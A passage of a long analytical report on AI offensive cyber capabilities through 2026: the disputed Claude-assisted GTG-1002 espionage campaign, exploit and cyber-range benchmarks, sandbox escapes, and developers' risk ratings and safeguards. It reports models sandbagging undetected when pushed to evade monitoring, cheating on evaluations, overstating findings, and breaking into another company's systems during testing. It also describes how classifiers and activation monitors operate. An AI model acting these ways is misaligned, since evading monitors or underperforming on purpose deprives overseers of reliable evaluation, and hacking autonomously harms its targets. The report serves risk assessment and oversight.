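Measured by labor, the human share would be one eleventh, or 9%, based on Graham's "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. If only the important decisions to go ahead with an attack are counted, people made all of them.

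These calculations leave out the time people spent building the framework, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If each of the 30 targets had needed one run of the first example, Claude would have worked for 30 to 120 hours in total and the operators for 1 to 5. If one engineer had also spent four 40-hour weeks building the framework, a figure chosen only for illustration, people would have put in between 57% and 85% of all the hours. The human share would fall each time the group reused the framework against new targets, which is a large part of why such software is worrying.

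Time is also a poor measure because an ordinary network scanner can run for hours unattended, and nobody would credit it with most of the hacking. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained after the disclosure that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have done. Without that information, the 80 to 90% figure is believable as a description of how little the operators did once the framework was running, but not as a measure of how much of the skill came from Claude.

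### The speed of the attack

Anthropic inferred much of Claude's autonomy from the volume of requests and the pace and patterns of the activity. It wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Anthropic originally wrote that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, a day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", and Fortune (2025) quoted the corrected wording that day.

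This was an error of roughly a factor of a thousand in a number the company was using as evidence. The company's conclusion still partly holds, because nobody could type several detailed requests a second into a chat window. But a simple script can easily send requests that fast, so the rate shows that software was sending them, but not how much judgement Claude exercised in answering them.

Anthropic also reported that Claude was taking in far more data than it was writing out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. This is better evidence that Claude was doing the work itself, though Anthropic again released no figures.

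### The limits that Anthropic reported

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check every result carefully.

That is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting 2 to 10 minutes. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic supposed, or they did much of the checking outside the times it gave, and the human share was larger than those times imply. Some checking would have been automatic, since a false password fails when somebody tries it.

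The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded that such attacks could spread quickly and that less experienced groups could "potentially" carry them out. The claim about spread is reasonably well supported, since anyone can download the tools. The campaign is weaker evidence that less experienced groups could do the same, because by Anthropic's own account the people behind it were well resourced and professionally coordinated, and they had built a complicated system before they began. They were very different from the "technical non-expert" in the safety case template described earlier. If Claude let one skilled operator do the work of ten, the template's skill tiers do not account for that kind of help.

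Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own platform, which it acknowledged when it wrote that the case "likely" reflected how attackers use other companies' models as well. The 80 to 90% figure has the same limit, because the company had no direct view of planning meetings, work done by hand, or anything the group did with another model. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to additional teams for longer operations, and the figure doesn't include those teams' work.

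### What security researchers objected to

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's report. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some called it "made up", while others thought the company had overstated a real incident.

The most common complaint was that the report was missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that let other organizations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Security companies normally publish these when they report an attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack, made a similar point and added that little of the report was verifiable. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's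 report with one that the security firm Volexity published in October, which included indicators for another group with suspected links to China.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with, and did not want to make them public. Graham repeated under oath that the company had shared them with partners, including other frontier AI developers. Private sharing addresses the concern that defenders received no help, but it does not let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

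Published indicators could have confirmed that the intrusions took place and perhaps who was behind them, but they would not have settled the argument about autonomy. Toby Lewis of the security firm Darktrace told SecureWorld that code behaves the same inside a victim's network whether a person or an AI wrote it. To judge what Claude contributed, researchers would need the material Easterly asked for, such as prompts, samples of code, and a record of where the model failed and how often people stepped in. Anthropic has reason to withhold some of that material, since attackers could use it as instructions, but counts of failures and interventions would have revealed little of use to them.

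Anthropic and its critics disagreed less about the campaign's autonomy than the headlines suggested. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mitrokotsa described the campaign as "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction, and thought that attackers could achieve similar efficiency with existing frameworks and scripts. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but the overall story probably overstated. Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that "most autonomous" was a relative term and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The remaining disputes are over Anthropic's emphasis, in phrases such as "largely executed without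 human intervention", and how far scripts could have replaced the model.

Mitrokotsa's claim seems too strong on that last point. Scripts can scan a network and try a list of passwords, but they are much worse at reading an unfamiliar database and deciding which of its contents would interest an intelligence service. Anthropic reports that Claude did this for hours at a stretch.

Other researchers doubted that anything about the campaign was new. Beaumont noted that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could already detect them. Anthropic conceded this, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally novel attack techniques. The company bases its claim to a "first" on the attack's organization and scale. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, defended that claim to Live Science. He called the attacks themselves "trivial and not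 scary" and said the scary part was that the AI largely orchestrated them itself. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief who testified alongside Graham, took the same view.

Even as a claim about orchestration, "first" needs qualifying. The August extortion case had many of the same features, and earlier in 2025 researchers at NYU had built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. CyberScoop makes the safer, narrower claim that Anthropic's is believed to be the first publicly known case of a state using such a process in successful attacks. The NYU work also makes Anthropic's basic account easier to believe, because it shows that people outside the company could get a model to do this kind of work.

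The attribution to China also drew suspicion. A well-known researcher called the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose a closely monitored American service over a private model, and suggested that the group wanted to be caught to send a message to Washington.

Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks, and that technical evidence from the network they used to disguise their connections also supported the attribution. The working hours are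 weak evidence, since they would fit many people in that part of the world and an impostor could imitate them. The overlaps in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. Graham said the group would use Claude because American models were the best available. One problem with Saade's theory is that the group went to considerable trouble to hide. The attackers' nationality hardly matters for judging what Claude could do, although their skill does.

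The last objection was that Anthropic stood to gain from the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had announced that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code, but another researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a bug and its fix.

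Anthropic did stand to gain from the story. It ended the report by recommending AI for cyber defense, which it sells. At the December hearing Graham used the campaign to argue for government testing of AI models and for tighter limits on exports of AI chips to China, both of which the company already favored. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models of its own. The report itself does not call for restrictions on open models. Parts of the story were also unflattering to Anthropic, which had to admit that spies had used its product to break into companies and governments and that it took up to two weeks to notice. Anthropic's interest may have led it to choose dramatic words, and the phrase "physically impossible request rates" seems to be an example. Supposing that it invented the campaign is a much bigger step, because the company would also have had to describe the invention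 to Congress under oath and tell other AI companies to look for it.

### What came out later

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to request testimony. The letter repeats the company's account in detail, including the 80 to 90% figure. Its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article, so it does not independently confirm the account. The committee's press release from the same day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), describes the campaign more cautiously in its headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

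At the hearing three weeks later, some descriptions of the campaign went beyond what Anthropic had reported. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, called it the first AI-powered cyberattack against the United States, and Coates's written statement placed the targets "across the United States". Anthropic had described targets in multiple countries, and Graham's statement that day referred to "foreign governments and global companies". The company has not said how many of the 30 targets were American.

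Graham's testimony is the most useful later evidence, and it mostly supports a moderate reading of the original report. Graham confirmed under oath that most attempts failed, that people approved the main steps and that the methods were familiar, but stood by the 80 to 90% figure. This evidence still came from Anthropic, as did a threat report published in September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in that report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. If those accounts are accurate, the division of labor in GTG-1002 was an early example of a common pattern, which makes it more credible that one group was working this way in September 2025.

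## How good did models become at finding and exploiting software flaws?

An attacker must take several steps to use a software flaw, and models did not become good at all of them at once. The first step is finding the flaw. Researchers usually show that a flaw is real with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can trigger the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

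To do harm, the attacker needs an exploit. In a browser or an operating system, this usually means turning the bug into primitives, which are small, reliable abilities such as reading or overwriting a chosen part of the program's memory. The attacker then combines primitives until the program runs the attacker's own code (arbitrary code execution). In a browser, the attacker may also need further flaws to escape the sandbox, a walled-off environment where the browser runs code from web pages. A whole attack takes longer still, because the attacker has to move between machines on an organization's network to reach the target data or equipment.

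In Anthropic's results from September 2026, models found flaws far more often than they exploited them. In a test called OSS-Fuzz, after a Google project, the company gave its models about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. The gap between finding and exploiting is not entirely due to a lack of skill, because many bugs that crash a program can't be exploited any further.

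Anthropic had not specifically trained Opus 5 for hacking and thought the model's skill at it probably came from general improvement. If so, a developer can't keep a model from learning to find flaws simply by leaving hacking out of its training.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model that Anthropic withheld from general release largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking exercises. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it solved every one on all ten attempts. About six months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of a similar selection at least once in ten attempts.

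On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 with 30 attempts per task.

Anthropic used its work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to build a test of whether models could exploit flaws in a modern browser, which neither benchmark requires. Opus 4.6 had found several flaws in Firefox 147 but wrote working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic gave its models 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defenses. A model earned full marks for running its own code and using it to copy a secret,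 and half marks for partial control.

Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all its successes used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. A model could therefore score very well by recognizing and exploiting two unusually good bugs, so the 250 attempts were far from independent tests of skill.

Anthropic removed those two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. So the first result had exaggerated the range of bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit.

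Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two easiest bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognized these bugs as the best candidates, tried to exploit them and failed. Once they were gone, it explored the others more deeply and had more success. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily show inability. Sonnet's original score was low partly because it kept choosing the wrong bugs, and a human attacker could have told it to try different ones.

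Among later models, Mythos 5 wrote a complete exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, though these scores probably also depend on the two easy bugs. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts but completed the exploit in only 52.4%.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

When a company publishes a fix for a software flaw, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the fix. ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on the skill this requires. It covers 41 fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to write an exploit. A program checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, so a model gets credit for partial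 progress.

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard test software, though one did so twice with its developer's own scaffold. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The model therefore seems to have done more than repeat its training data.

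Mythos Preview did less well on ExploitGym, a broader benchmark that then had 898 tasks drawn from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours per task and the optional security defenses switched off, it exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (about 17%), compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 tasks, it captured the flag through a different flaw. Those captures do not count toward the score, although the difference would matter little to a real attacker.

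Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the test and stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The researchers calculated that the simulated amount stolen by Anthropic's recent models had doubled every 0.7 months. This amount can grow much faster than hacking skill, because one extra success against a contract holding millions of dollars can double the total even if the model has improved only slightly.

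By September, one model had reached the maximum score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI gave a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieved arbitrary code execution. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 achieved arbitrary code execution in 222 of 410 individual runs. The two figures don't show which model is better, because OpenAI counted flaws and Anthropic counted runs.

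OpenAI itself doubted that the perfect score reflected only skill, because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit for the flaw Astra had been assigned.

OpenAI therefore assembled a new test set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. It could not have memorized those two flaws, because nobody had published them.

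Contamination probably inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench, but its underlying skill also improved a lot. In SRE-Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The test uses 19 privately written programs that could not have been in the training data. With four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%.

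### Astra against hardened targets

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task).

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. OpenAI said the final attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, Astra found new flaws and used one to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control, all in less than 12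 hours. That exploit works only if the attacker is already running code on the machine.

These results go well beyond Anthropic's Firefox test, which ran without the sandbox and gave the model known crashes to start from. They were also central to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, reached a less dramatic conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes three sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, the model attacks real software and devices with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

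| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. It found a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But it solved none of the seven elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

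That seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. The two groups may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra the source code, dozens of subagents and more than a day to work. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can break at least one well-defended browser under such generous conditions, but Irregular's results suggest that it cannot yet do so routinely.

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, yet both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on the easy ones than on either. The inability template described earlier depends on the assumption that a model which fails at the easiest serious attacks will probably fail at harder ones. These scores are a reason to doubt that assumption for models, although it is reasonable for people, who tend to learn easy things first.

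### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit gets an attacker onto one machine. Evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can move from that machine through the rest of a network. In April, external testers told Anthropic that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of their private ranges, a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours to complete. The model moved through it using outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common in real organizations.

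The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack with 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over fully. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

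Anthropic's external testers reported that in the April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete a range simulating operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI had the same result with its industrial range, "Cooling Tower". The external testers also put the model in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and it found no new exploit that would let it escape.

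Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had become stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. Anthropic wrote in April that the industrial range put a limit on the size of the model's improvement. That limit no longer held by May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

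It is harder to tell whether the sandbox failure still holds. The closest later evidence is OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which has 22 targets modeled on components OpenAI uses to confine its own systems, such as the software that runs code and the gateways that control internet access. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke 1, and all but one of the flaws in the benchmark were zero-days. So a later model can find new exploits in parts of a sandbox. But OpenAI surrounds these components with containers and hardened virtual machines, which the benchmark leaves out, so the result doesn't show that Astra could escape from the whole arrangement. Still, this result and Astra's escape from the browser's sandbox make it unsafe to assume that a patched sandbox will hold a current model.

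### How fast models improved

AISI tracks progress with time horizons. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to compare models over time.

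In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

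Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI used data from METR, a research nonprofit, to calculate that time horizons in software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months.

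These estimates agree well given how rough each one is. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. A doubling time also describes the past few models, and the next ones may not follow the same trend.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the complaint that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and caused far less alarm when released. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview was therefore a real jump, though the wide interval leaves the size of that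 jump uncertain.

Models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which put it four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Because a developer cannot withdraw such a model, the case for its safety depends heavily on the claim that it is unable to do serious harm. On these figures, that claim stops being true of open models within months of when it stops being true of closed ones.

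### When a model passes every test

An argument that a model cannot do serious harm needs a test that the model fails. Evaluators can tell roughly where a model's ability ends if it solves half the challenges, but if it solves all of them, they know only that its ability extends beyond the hardest one, not by how much. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Most of the tests that developers relied on in 2025 are now too easy to measure the best models well. Anthropic said in April that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models, and by September it had dropped CyberGym as well. OpenAI retired its own CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the three evaluations it had used to decide whether to classify a model as High. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit, and without the limit success rates are too high for AISI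 to calculate a time horizon.

Once a model gets a perfect score on CTF challenges, its developer can no longer use them to show that the model is safe. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the challenges still leave out much of what a real attack involves. But the developer has to either find a harder test that the model fails, or stop arguing that the model can't do serious harm and rely on safeguards.

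Models do better on harder tests when they can work for longer, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on the ranges. A model that fails at that limit might succeed with more computing, which a well-funded attacker can pay for. AISI has also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as a success. Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, but it can also show hacking skill, because much of hacking is finding unintended ways into a system.

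### What undefended tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The absence of defenders could make a large difference, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and stop the attack as soon as they notice one. The attacker would go unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95^32), so a model that finishes the undefended range in 6 of 10 attempts would succeed about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time. These detection rates are invented, and the ranges do not measure real ones.

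Irregular's tests are the best direct evidence of how well models avoid detection, and they show almost no progress. Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol. Pattern Labs had also reported 51% for GPT-5 in August 2025, though its challenges may have been different.

Real defenses may not be very good either. AISI reported that when its engineers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of their own research platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A test of one cheap product is weak evidence of what an attentive security team would catch, but many organizations have no better defense. A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try many organizations at once, as GTG-1002 did with about 30.

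Astra's browser and kernel results do not have this weakness, because attackers can find flaws and write exploits on their own computers.

By September 2026, developers and testers could point to few remaining failures. Astra had not solved an elite FrontierCyber challenge or become noticeably better at avoiding detection, and nobody had shown that a model could reliably take over a large, actively defended network. Anthropic also wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1. It may have meant entirely new methods of attack, since models had already found new flaws and Mythos Preview had carried out an exploit plan that specialists thought too complex to attempt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so this list describes an earlier generation of models.

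## How did developers' conclusions change in 2026, and what does safety rest on now?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI rated its newest model below High, the lower of its two thresholds for hacking ability. Less than nine months later, it released a model it rated Critical. Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their formal ratings less, but both now apply safeguards to models below the top level of their own frameworks.

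| Developer | Date in 2026 | Model | Conclusion about hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, a first for OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Before 7 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical |
| OpenAI | 7 August | Astra, in development | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| OpenAI | 1 September | Astra | Critical |
| OpenAI | 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Released at Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
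| OpenAI | 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High |
| Anthropic | 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted to partners by choice |
| Anthropic | 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lower of two risk tiers, with extra blocking on Fable 5, the public version |
| Anthropic | 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Strongest hacking ability of any Anthropic release, with wider blocking on Fable 5.1 |
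| Google DeepMind | Undated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |

In December 2025, OpenAI warned of High as a danger to prepare for, but the rating soon stopped being unusual. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.5 Instant, a first for its fast Instant models, and in September to GPT-6 Luna, which it calls its most cost-efficient model yet.

It is unclear how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formally rated GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, their newest as of December 2026. OpenAI is very unlikely to have rated GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical, because its predecessor was rated Critical. Anthropic's and Google's new models may have the same ratings as their predecessors or higher ones.

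### Anthropic's choice and Google's alert

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start, after seeing the model find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

By June Anthropic was rating hacking ability under another framework, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs operations entirely by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but thought its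 test results were strong enough to justify blocking that Tier 1 did not require.

Anthropic now has a formal scale for hacking, which it lacked in 2025, but its strictest measures went beyond what the scale required, so it can relax them without breaking its own rules. In June, nine weeks after it restricted Mythos Preview, it released a slightly more capable model to the public with new safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", evidently meaning a different threshold from the one between its tiers.

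The same model could be rated Critical by OpenAI and Tier 1 by Anthropic, so a Tier 1 rating does not mean that a model is less dangerous than a Critical one. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to the first, which concerns zero-day exploits. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires both full autonomy and new offensive methods. The Frontier Model Forum adds that any such threshold is hard to set, since abilities that look advanced today may become commonplace in defensive work.

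Google DeepMind's known conclusion is the closest to the old argument that models could not do serious harm. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of an archived copy of Google's card, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. It also describes the model as better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier model presumably fell short of the critical level too.

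But Google kept safeguards active on Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the model was below the critical level. On 17 April, Google DeepMind (2025) updated a post about its framework to add "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the change, a model at a tracked level gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches the critical level.

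### What "cannot rule out" changes

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It started tightening controls immediately, before it confirmed the rating on 1 September. It began isolating test environments, restricting network and tool access, and encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also monitored Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

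The "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof. Leaving aside cheating and leaked answers, testers can miss ability but cannot demonstrate ability that a model lacks, so their results set only a lower limit on its true ability. A developer who waits for proof adds stronger safeguards only when that lower limit reaches the threshold. A developer who follows the "cannot rule out" rule adds them unless it can establish an upper limit below the threshold. The rules disagree when testers have not demonstrated ability at the threshold but the developer cannot show that the model's true ability is below it. In that case, only the second rule requires the stronger safeguards before release.

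Developers' tests are much better at establishing a lower bound on a model's hacking ability than an upper bound. OpenAI calls Astra's results a lower bound, as it did GPT-5's. By September, few tests remained that the best models failed.

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the failure is now weaker evidence that it lacks that ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a developer who argues that a future model can't do something will also have to show that the model was trying during the tests.

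In November 2025, an OpenAI model could excel on all three of the company's cyber evaluations and still rate below High. In August 2026, strong preliminary results and expert opinion were enough for OpenAI to apply safeguards for the level above High. But OpenAI still decides when its doubts are serious enough to trigger safeguards, and it has not published a score or probability as the threshold.

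OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it only delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during testing. It continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run. Four days later it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Because it announced both at once, there was no period in which OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical but not yet declared its safeguards adequate.

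### The safeguards that replaced inability

Developers now claim that a model could help cause serious harm but that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This is the control argument from the safety case template described earlier. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

OpenAI built its case around three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It assesses whole campaigns as well as single requests, because a user can spread harmless-looking steps over many sessions and accounts, as GTG-1002 did with Claude in 2025.

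Astra's training should make it refuse when an ordinary customer asks for a working software exploit. OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI also added a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which Astra refuses most dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve either attack or defense.

If the model starts to answer anyway, classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for forbidden content, are meant to stop it. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation to see whether it concerns hacking and sends suspicious ones to a slower model. That model reasons about how dangerous the answer is and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while working, and can pause an answer for another check.

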